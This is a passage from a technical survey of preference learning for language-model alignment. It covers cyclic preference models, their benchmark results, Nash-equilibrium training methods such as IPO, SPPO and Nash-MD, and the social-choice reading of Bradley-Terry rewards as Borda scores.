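Lee and colleagues also bound the total shortfall over T rounds in which the learner collects a comparison and updates its policy. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space and the learner always uses its current best estimate, the bound grows only as (log T)², up to smaller logarithmic factors. But it contains d⁴, where d is the number of features. This factor is a trillion for 1,000 features, so the bound is not very informative for a language model with thousands of them. A second method explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound grows faster, as √T, but depends on the rank instead of directly on d. Neither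 result covers learning useful features from text, which is GPM's main difficulty.

### Accuracy on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They took three responses to a prompt and compared each pair on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, while B might beat C on helpfulness. They kept the trios whose labels formed a cycle and made four datasets, each using three of the four criteria and containing 216 to 363 examples.

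| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A model that gives each response a single score must get at least one of the three comparisons in a three-response cycle wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 66.7%. Bradley-Terry came close to this limit on three of the datasets. GPM's perfect scores confirm that a network can learn vectors that represent cyclic preferences.

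These experiments do not show that GPM can predict cycles on new prompts. The researchers trained the model for 50 passes over each small dataset and tested it on the same dataset, though they report using different pairs for testing. No rater expressed these cycles, either. A rater who knew that the criterion changed between comparisons would be answering three different questions, and a separate score for each criterion would explain every answer.

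Zhang and colleagues also give two examples of UltraFeedback responses that they believe could form a cycle without a change of criteria. They argue that some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C and others C to A, but they did not ask any evaluators. Neither example produces a cycle when the responses are compared by how many of the four criteria each wins.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

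*RewardBench* (2024) tests preference models on prompts with one chosen and one rejected response. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and GPM on the same set of about 80,000 pairs, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later repeated the comparison and added HRC. The table gives the average accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Base model | Preference model | Zhang and colleagues | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* |
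|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, one plane | 80.33% | 80.99% |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, two planes | 80.43% | 80.79% |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, three planes | 82.29% | – |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, one plane | – | 82.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.56% | 90.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, one plane | 91.37% | 91.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, four planes | 91.90% | – |
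| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, two planes | – | 91.99% |

In the original experiment, GPM improved on Bradley-Terry by up to 7.4 points with Gemma-2B and 1.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B. In the repeat, its lead with Gemma-2B was only 1.2 points, mainly because Bradley-Terry scored almost five points higher than in the original. One possible reason is that the repeat used the constant of 0.1 in the loss for every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it only for GPM.

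Other design choices matter about as much as the vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 versions of GPM on Llama-3.1-8B, with different numbers of planes and with or without the prompt-dependent scale and the length limit. The versions' average scores ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, and three scored below the Bradley-Terry model. Reporting the best version also favors GPM, because Bradley-Terry had only one version.

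The training data can matter more than any of these choices. A pair model built on Llama 3 8B averaged 87.1% over the same four categories on the original RewardBench leaderboard. It is more flexible than either GPM or Bradley-Terry, but it scored lower than a Bradley-Terry model of the same size trained on different data.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is harder because most of its 1,865 items require a model to pick the one correct response out of four. Its Ties category instead has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model should rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

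On Llama-3.1-8B, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports average accuracies of 70.10% for Bradley-Terry, 70.08% for GPM with one plane, 69.69% for GPM with two planes and 70.95% for HRC with one plane. These averages weight all categories equally, although the categories differ greatly in size. The table converts the percentages into counts of correct items, using the category sizes given by Malik and colleagues.

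| Category | Items | Bradley-Terry | GPM, one plane | HRC, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 307 | 316 | 325 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 118 | 114 | 110 |
| Safety | 450 | 417 | 415 | 418 |
| Focus | 495 | 450 | 466 | 469 |
| Ties | 102 | 75 | 73 | 76 |
| All items | 1,865 | 1,422 | 1,438 | 1,454 |

HRC got 32 more items right than Bradley-Terry. Almost all its gains were in factuality and focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic. It did worse than Bradley-Terry in mathematics.

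The researchers say the Ties result confirms that HRC handles preferences that neither Bradley-Terry nor GPM can master alone. But the improvement from 73.53% to 74.51% is one question out of 102. Removing the length limit from HRC's vectors gained one more. All the Ties percentages in the paper correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that they measure accuracy alone. The official score also depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A Bradley-Terry model can in principle get full marks on both measures by giving all the correct answers the same high score.

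### Cycles or extra flexibility

No item in RewardBench or RewardBench 2 requires a model to represent a cycle. A scalar reward can answer every item correctly by giving the highest score to the chosen response in each RewardBench pair and to the one correct response out of four in RewardBench 2. The accuracy gains of GPM and HRC must therefore come from something other than representing cycles in the test.

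Cycles in the training data could still have helped indirectly. If no single ranking fits all the labels, the vectors might fit the conflicting ones and leave the rest of the model more accurate. But the vectors could also help without any cycles, for instance by letting the importance of a quality depend on which responses the model is comparing. The extra parameters are an unlikely explanation, since two to eight output numbers add very little to a network with billions of parameters. The scale, the length limit and the constant in the loss also affect training, even when they cannot change a prediction directly. In a GPM with one plane, for example, a positive scale never changes which response wins.

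Removing parts of HRC had mixed effects on its average RewardBench 2 score. With Gemma-2B and one plane, replacing the prompt-dependent scale with a fixed one lowered the average from 57.63% to 56.49%, close to the best GPM's 56.40%. With Llama-3.1-8B and two planes, the same change raised the average from 70.67% to 71.04%, and removing the length limit raised it to 71.25%, higher than any version of the full model. These changes are as large as HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry, and the paper does not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of them is due to chance.

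Malik and colleagues list a score of 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a Bradley-Terry model also based on Llama-3.1-8B. It scores 13 points higher than HRC, and its developers trained it on 26 million filtered pairs instead of about 80,000. On these benchmarks, better data has so far raised scores much more than a richer preference model has.

A fairer test of the vectors would give a Bradley-Terry model the same loss constant, bounded output and prompt-dependent scale. Researchers could also use the Hodge decomposition to remove the cyclic part of HRC's log-odds after training and check whether accuracy falls. To find out whether GPM predicts real cycles, they would need people to compare each pair among the same three responses several times, on prompts the model had not been trained on.

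## Training toward a Nash equilibrium instead of the highest reward

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the reward produces only the highest-scoring response. If the leading responses form a cycle, a majority prefers some other response to that one. A policy's win rate also depends on its opponent, and the policy that does best against one opponent can lose to another. Training can instead aim for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

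### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a preference model that gives P(y beats y′) for any two responses to a prompt. The win rate of one policy against another is the average of this probability when y comes from π and y′ from π′:

P(π beats π′) = E[P(y beats y′)].

Now imagine two players who each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is P(π beats π′) and the second player's is P(π′ beats π). The payoffs always sum to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The Nash policy is the choice with the best worst case:

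π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a solution. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to at most 1 − v. By the theorem, the highest win rate that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit her, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. The theorem applies only if players can randomize, which they can here because a policy is a probability distribution over responses. With many prompts, the players play a separate game for each.

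Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the same solution from social choice theory, where it is called the minimax winner. If a single reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximizes that reward.

### Three responses in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A policy that writes them with probabilities a, b and c has these win rates:

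- against A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6
- against B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6
- against C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

A policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c wins at least half the time against each response only if c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, which makes the three probabilities equal. The Nash policy therefore writes each response a third of the time, and it wins exactly half the time against any opponent. A policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C.

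A Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses equal scores. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is then the reference policy, and without one, every policy earns the same reward. But a slight change in the mix of raters breaks the tie. Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose rankings produced this cycle in an earlier example, can each represent a group of raters. If Ana's group makes up 34% of the population and the other two 33% each, the fitted scores are about 0.013 for A, 0 for B and −0.013 for C, and the policy that maximizes the reward writes only A. If Chloe's group has the extra percentage point instead, it writes only C. The Nash policy barely changes in either case. When Ana's group is the largest, the Nash policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%.

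Munos and colleagues use a similar population to argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better and is less sensitive to who is in the sample. However, reward training shifts entirely to a single response only when the KL penalty vanishes. In the example with 34%, reward training multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against C by only 1.3 when β is 0.1, and by 14 when β is 0.01.

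### The game with a KL penalty

Developers want the Nash policy to stay near the reference policy π₀ too, so Munos and colleagues charge each player for drifting away from it:

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

They prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. Against a fixed opponent, a player faces the ordinary RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so the familiar exact solution applies. At the equilibrium the opponent is π* itself, which gives

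π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(P(y beats π*)/β) / Z.

The Nash policy is optimal for a reward that depends on the policy itself, so nobody can compute the reward first and then train on it.

The penalty can change the solution substantially. In the 2/3 cycle, if the reference policy writes A, B and C 80%, 10% and 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the Nash policy of the penalized game writes them about 63%, 7% and 30% of the time. If the penalty is not counted, a policy that always writes C would beat this one 59% of the time.

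### IPO: a fixed opponent

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the circularity by holding the opponent fixed. It maximizes

P(π beats μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. As in DPO, the normalizing constant cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. The best policy then has a margin between y and y′ of

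d = P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ),

where d is the same expression that stands inside σ in the DPO loss. A developer doesn't need to estimate these win rates. If both responses in each pair come from μ, it is enough to minimize (d − 1/2)² over the pairs, with y the response that the rater chose. The result is correct on average, because the wins and losses of each response balance out to its win rate. Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss on a pair is lowest at a finite margin, 1/2.

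IPO finds the best response to μ, but that response can lose to other policies. Suppose μ writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In the 2/3 cycle, C then wins 54% of the time against μ, A wins 50% and B wins 46%. With a weak penalty, the policy would write almost nothing but C, and another policy that always wrote B would beat it about two thirds of the time.

### SPO and SPPO: self-play

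The obvious repair is to replace the opponent after every round with the newest policy. The classic update for such games, multiplicative weights, raises the probability of each response according to its win rate against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · e^(η · P(y beats πₜ)) / Zₜ,

where η is the step size. In the 2/3 cycle, this update never brings the policy closer to the Nash policy. The KL divergence from π* to the current policy changes in each round by

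log Zₜ − η · P(π* beats πₜ).

The second term is η/2, because the Nash policy in this cycle wins half the time against every policy. Zₜ is the average of e^(η · P(y beats πₜ)) over the current policy's responses. The average exponent is η/2, because a policy wins half the time against itself. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the average exponent, so log Zₜ is at least η/2. The policy therefore circles the equilibrium and drifts outward, shifting toward C when it produces too much A, then toward B when it produces too much C.

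Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies does converge for any learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret is the total by which the algorithm falls short of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If the regret after T rounds is R, the average policy is within 2R/T of a minimax winner, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

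Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs only one policy in memory, because two players who start from the same policy and make the same updates always have identical policies. In each round, SPO samples several responses from the policy, has a preference model compare each pair, and gives each response a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes this reward. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than on language models.

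Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method for language models independently, and the near-identical name SPPO has caused some confusion. They rewrite the multiplicative-weights update as

log(πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y)) = η · P(y beats πₜ) − log Zₜ

and fit it by regression. Each round samples K responses per prompt from the current policy, estimates every response's win rate against the other samples, and minimizes the average of

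(log(π(y) / πₜ(y)) − η · (win rate − 1/2))².

Here η/2 approximates log Zₜ, which would take a lot of work to estimate. The true value lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so the approximation is good when η is small but can be poor when it is large.

DPO and IPO control only the gap in probability between two responses, so training can widen the gap while making both responses less likely. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest. Wu and colleagues consider this important when each prompt has only one pair of responses.

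The shortfall of the average policy provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that each round solves its regression exactly, with the true log Zₜ. Using the average policy would mean storing all T language models and picking one at random for each answer. The theorem guarantees nothing for a developer who runs a few rounds and keeps the last model. SPO and SPPO also solve the game without a penalty for moving away from the original reference policy, since each round only keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

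### Nash-MD: an opponent mixed with the reference policy

Munos and colleagues wanted the last policy to converge, and their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), needs only a small change to self-play. It first mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ).

It then computes each response's win rate against this mixture, and takes a multiplicative-weights step from the mixture instead of from πₜ:

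πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · e^(η · P(y beats mₜ)).

The mixing pulls the policy inward and counteracts the outward drift. Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 2η²,

where π* is the Nash policy of the penalized game. The pull is proportional to η and the drift to η², so small steps favor the pull. If η shrinks at the right rate, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). Bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and 800,000 when β is 0.01.

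The proof treats the policy as a table with one adjustable probability per response. Sampling whole responses from the mixture of the current and reference policies is impractical for a language model, so implementations mix the two policies' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. The version for neural networks also allows the reference policy's share to be set anywhere from zero, which is pure self-play, to one, which trains against the reference policy alone. In the team's summarization test, shares from an eighth to three eighths did best.

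### Convergence without a penalty

The Nash policy of the penalized game can be exploitable in the original game, as in the example with 63%, 7% and 30%. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), an algorithm that seeks the Nash equilibrium of the original game directly. Each round, OMWU computes two updates from the same base policy. The first produces a trial policy, using the win rates against the previous trial policy as a forecast. The second produces the actual new policy, using the win rates against the new trial policy. Looking one step ahead reduces the circling.

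After an initial phase, the last policy converges linearly, meaning that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Chen and colleagues also describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear. However, the bound that Munos and colleagues prove for a fixed step size shrinks linearly only down to a floor of about 2η/β, and getting below that floor requires ever smaller steps.

The OMWU theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, which is possible only if every response wins exactly half the time against that equilibrium policy. Gibberish would have to do as well as a good answer, so the condition may hold for a handful of comparable responses but not for everything a language model could write. The guaranteed speed also depends on the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 100 responses, that cube is at most a millionth, although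 Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose. They tested OMWU on artificial games with 10 and 100 responses and lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model.

### Nash Prox: solving a series of easier games

Real training changes the parameters of a network, not the probabilities of single responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyzes self-play under this condition. It shows that plain self-play by gradient steps is the same as IPO when both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the current policy. The last policy in this self-play converges if β is large enough. In experiments on artificial games with a small β, policies sometimes got worse during training.

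They add a second KL penalty, with weight β/η, toward the previous stage's solution, or toward the reference policy in the first stage. Each stage is then a game with a total penalty weight of β(1 + 1/η), which self-play can solve reliably. The extra penalty does not bias the final result, because it disappears once successive policies agree. If every stage is solved exactly, the KL divergence from the Nash policy falls by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per stage. With η = 0.1, the total penalty weight is eleven times β, and reducing the divergence to a tenth takes up to about 47 stages. A larger η needs fewer stages but makes each one harder to solve.

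Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy of this two-level method converges under smoothness conditions, which they verify for simple policies but not for language models. The proof does not cover Nash Prox, the version they use in practice, which replaces the separate stages with an anchor whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's.

### ENPO: responses that the policy never tries

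Most of these analyses assume that the preference probabilities are known. In practice, a developer has to pay for comparisons, and training on a policy's own samples gives no information about responses the policy never generates. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case where this lack of information causes the failure of INPO, a standard iterative method that fits each self-play update to preference pairs. Unless the number of samples grows exponentially with 1/β, the policy most likely stays far from the equilibrium. With β = 0.01, their bound implies at least a 50% chance that the policy has made no real progress after nine billion samples.

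In the formula for the penalized Nash policy, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium can raise the odds of one response against another by a factor of up to e^(1/β) relative to the reference policy. With a small β, the equilibrium can give high probability to responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) looks for such responses deliberately. Each round has three steps:

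1. It collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from a separate "explorer" policy, and estimates each response's win rate against the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to these win rates, with an extra term that rewards the probability of the current policy's own recent samples. This keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. It chooses the next explorer to write responses on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree most, relative to how far the existing data limit that disagreement.

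Nan and colleagues prove that the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. The guarantee applies to the average policy or the best policy of the run, not the last one. The method still needs many comparisons, with the number in round t proportional to t³. Their practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with a less demanding approximation.

| Method | Opponent during training | Penalty toward the original reference | Policy that the guarantee covers |
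|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Fixed policy | Yes | Final policy, against that opponent only |
| SPO and SPPO | Current policy | No | Average |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference | Yes | Last |
| OMWU | Current policy, one step ahead | No | Last, if an equilibrium uses every response |
| Two-level method behind Nash Prox | Current policy | Yes | Last |
| ENPO | Current policy, with an explorer for sampling | Yes | Average or best |

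### Successive refinement with a Markov chain

Training for the worst case can seem an odd way to prepare a chatbot, since its users are not trying to defeat it. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, criticize the Nash objective as pessimistic and replace the simultaneous game with a sequence of revisions. Given a current response x, their method draws the next response y with probability proportional to

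π₀(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x, for instance the log-odds. Repeating this step gives a Markov chain, in which each response depends only on the one before. The aligned policy is the distribution at which the chain settles.

This distribution always exists, and the chain approaches it at a rate that depends on how cyclic the preferences are. Let s be the smallest achievable worst-case error, over all pairs, when U(x, y) is approximated by a number for x plus a number for y. If U is the log-odds, s is zero under Bradley-Terry and otherwise lies between a third of the largest curl (the sum of log-odds around a trio) and the full curl. Each step multiplies the distance from the final distribution by at most s or 1 − e^(−2s), whichever is smaller. For the 2/3 cycle, s is 0.69.

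Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the penalized Nash policy agree closely when s is small. For both, the first round gives an ordinary RLHF policy whose reward is a response's average utility against the reference policy's responses. The second round adds the main effect of the cycles, and later rounds add only smaller corrections. So if cycles are weak, two rounds of Nash training would achieve most of what more rounds could. But the utility in the Nash game is the win probability divided by β, so a small β magnifies the cycles. For the 2/3 cycle, s is 1/(6β), or about 1.7 when β is 0.1, which is not small.

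A practical advantage of the chain is that a user could keep asking for revisions. In the 2/3 cycle with a uniform reference policy, Ana needs an average of three independent draws from the Nash policy to see her favorite response, A. If each revision is the response that beats the current one, she needs an average of only two. Koriyama and Liang present this as a benefit of conditioning on the current response, but showing the three responses in random order without repeats would also take two draws on average. Ana also has to stop when she sees A, because the response that beats it is C, her least favorite. No one has yet implemented the method for a language model, and sampling from the revision step is an unsolved practical problem.

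### When the Nash policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues show that if there are no tied pairs and the KL penalty tends to zero, the Nash policy always gives the same response when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and randomizes otherwise.

A policy that always writes y is a Nash policy only if no response beats y more than half the time. If there are no ties, y then beats every other response, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, any policy that sometimes writes something else loses to it more than half the time, so it cannot be a Nash policy. A Nash policy that mixes responses must use at least three. With only two, one would beat the other, and always writing that one would beat the mixture.

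A cycle alone therefore doesn't make the Nash policy mix responses. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% support. The Nash policy produces only the fourth, although nearly half the population prefers each of the others to it. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the policy doesn't mix when one response has even a bare majority against every other.

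They also prove that, under the assumptions of their theorem on cycles, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses n grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability falls as 1/√n for three raters, and the rate approaches 1/n for large panels. As with the theorem on cycles, real raters may agree more than the result assumes.

### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Choosing between answers by lottery has little benefit on a question of fact. If most raters recognize the correct answer, it is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy gives it every time. The policy randomizes only when the majority judgments don't single out an answer, and its accuracy is then the average accuracy of the responses in the mixture. Chawla and colleagues' results on city populations suggest that this can happen when language models are used as raters. When raters are confused about a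 fact, the remedy is to check it or to admit uncertainty. Mixing is harmless if the responses agree on the facts and differ only in length or tone.

Questions of opinion make a better case for randomizing. Liu and colleagues say that a single response suppresses minority views most on these questions. Swamy and colleagues argue that when no option suits everyone, randomizing at least avoids making a large group consistently unhappy. It spreads the disappointment more evenly but doesn't reduce it, as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows. If the policy always writes A, Ana gets her favorite, Chloe her second choice and Ben his last. If it mixes the three answers equally, each person gets their favorite, second and last choice equally often. In both cases, a third of the answers people receive are their favorite and a third are their least favorite.

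That is fairer to Ben, but it has drawbacks. A user who asks the same question twice may get opposite opinions, and someone who asks only once gets no benefit from the policy's balance over thousands of conversations. A policy given the user's identity could give all three their favorite. Without that information, a single response that sets out the competing views might beat each one-sided answer. That response would then be a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy would not need to randomize.

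## What Bradley-Terry training selects when its assumptions fail

Bradley-Terry training and Nash training can choose different responses even when the preferences contain no cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one head to head, a Nash policy outputs it. The Bradley-Terry model instead gives the highest reward to the response with the best average win rate, which may lose to another response head to head.

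### Why rewards follow average win rates

Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair from a distribution D, and let P(y beats z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a response from D:

Borda(y) = E[P(y beats z)], with z drawn from D.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry rewards put responses in the same order as their Borda scores when all pairs are equally likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for any D. It assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted reward for every response. The derivative of the average loss with respect to r(y) is

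D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y).

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The model matches each response's average win rate even when it mispredicts individual pairs. The KL-penalized policy keeps the same order, so the higher a response's Borda score, the more training raises its probability relative to the reference policy.

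### Five voters and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, because those three voters prefer it to both rivals. But red has the most wins:

- Red wins 7 times, 5 against green and 2 against blue.
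- Blue wins 6 times, 3 against each rival.
- Green wins 2 times, both against blue.

Bradley-Terry training therefore gives red the highest reward if the data cover all pairs equally. Solving the equations above yields rewards of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

| Preference | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
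| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model cannot represent both red's unanimous win over green and its narrow loss to blue, so it scores red above blue. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds of writing red rather than blue are about 21 times those of the reference policy.

The majorities in this example rank blue first, red second and green third, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Since blue beats red and red always beats green, the condition requires blue to beat green every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

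Such a reversal is impossible if the strong condition holds. When a majority prefers A to B, the condition implies that A does at least as well as B against every third response, so A has the higher Borda score whatever the distribution D. Under Thurstone's model, for example, Bradley-Terry training still finds the majority's favorite, although its probabilities are slightly wrong. It is not safe to assume that the condition holds for AI raters, because Chawla and colleagues found significant violations in most of their tests.

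Red may be the right choice, because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two voters in five. Suppose each voter's satisfaction is 1 for their favorite, 0 for their last choice and u for the one in between. Blue's average is 0.6 and red's is 0.4 + 0.6u, so red has the higher average if u is above 1/3. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable compromises over polarizing responses, but they also report the usual criticism that it rewards blandness.

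### Strong and weak preferences

The value of u does not affect how the voters answer, so no method can learn it from their choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Reward training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, although the information matters greatly to a minority and only slightly annoys everyone else. A Nash policy would omit the grant too, because with only two options both methods follow the majority.

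The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Except for some unusual distributions, Bradley-Terry training recovers the order if each response's utility varies around its average in the same way and independently of the others. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

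They found a similar problem in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison has no information about which criterion a rater used. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful.

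As a remedy, they trained a model that gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score, which averages out disagreement between raters. A harmful but helpful answer gets a wide distribution, because the two groups of raters disagree about it. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions reduced the rate of jailbreaks to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

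Borda scores also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three voters who prefer blue pretend to like green better than red, red drops to 4 wins, green rises to 5 and blue comes first with 6.

### How the sampled pairs change the reward

When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the data determine the rewards, but when the model is wrong, that choice can change the rewards even with unlimited data. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the model cannot fit the preferences exactly, some change in the sampling distribution changes the rewards. This happens because the fitted model must match each response's average win rate. If it mispredicts how often A beats B, sampling B more often changes A's actual and predicted averages by different amounts, so the old rewards no longer fit.

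In the example with colors, red's Borda score minus blue's is

0.4 · D(green) − 0.1 · (1 − D(green)).

Red therefore gets a higher reward than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. With one wording of each color, green's share is a third, so red's reward is higher. With three wordings each of red and blue and one of green, green's share is a seventh, so blue's reward is higher, even though everyone's opinion of the colors is the same in both cases.

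Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues (2025) for this sensitivity to near-copies. It gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate, and multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. Several wordings of red together get roughly the weight that one wording would have had, so adding another barely changes the rewards. The developer must still choose how to measure similarity, and that choice can determine whether green's weight is above or below a fifth.

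Collecting new comparisons during training also changes D. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the refitted rewards rank responses by their win rate against that policy, the same quantity that self-play methods such as SPPO use. In the example, blue would get the higher reward once the policy produced green less than a fifth of the time. Repeated reward training could then reach the Condorcet winner without a richer preference model, if earlier rounds had not made blue too rare to sample. With cyclic preferences, the policy could keep cycling among responses, as it does in self-play.

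A general preference model avoids the problem in principle, because it learns a separate probability for each pair. Sampling one pair more often makes the estimate for that pair more precise without changing what the model should predict for other pairs. The model still needs enough data on each kind of pair. A method such as IPO, which trains against a fixed opponent, also depends on the sampling policy even if the preference model is perfect.

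### Reward and win rate when Bradley-Terry is correct

Even when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences exactly, the policy with the highest average reward is not always the one that wins most often. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, which can be called poor, fair and excellent, with strengths of 1, 2 and 9 and rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9. If the policy is unrestricted, always writing the excellent response is best by both measures.

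Now suppose the policy must write the poor response exactly twice as often as the excellent one. It can write the poor response two thirds of the time and the excellent one a third of the time, for an average reward of (log 9)/3, or 0.73. It can also meet the restriction by always writing the fair response, for a reward of log 2, or 0.69. The mixture has the higher average reward, but the fair response beats it in 50 of 99 comparisons. This is possible because the excellent response's full reward goes into the average, however large it is, while each comparison it wins counts as only one win.

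A KL penalty has a similar effect, because it penalizes some policies more than others. The same β also has different effects in the two methods. In the earlier example with a preference probability of 0.88 and β = 0.1, reward training multiplied the reference policy's odds by 485 million. If those are the only two responses, Nash training with the same β multiplies the odds by e^((0.88 − 0.5)/0.1), or about 45. Comparing the two methods at the same β would therefore mostly measure how far each policy had moved from the reference.

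Without a penalty or other restriction, both methods choose the same response whenever the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. This is guaranteed under strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley-Terry implies. With two responses, it holds unless they are tied. A Condorcet winner always has a Borda score above one half, the average for responses drawn from D, so Bradley-Terry training can rank it below another response but never last.

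### The Nash policy as a maximal lottery

Voting theorists studied the Nash solution long before language models existed. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed the theory under the name maximal lotteries. A lottery here is a probability distribution over the options. For two options, the margin is

M(y, y′) = P(y beats y′) − P(y′ beats y).

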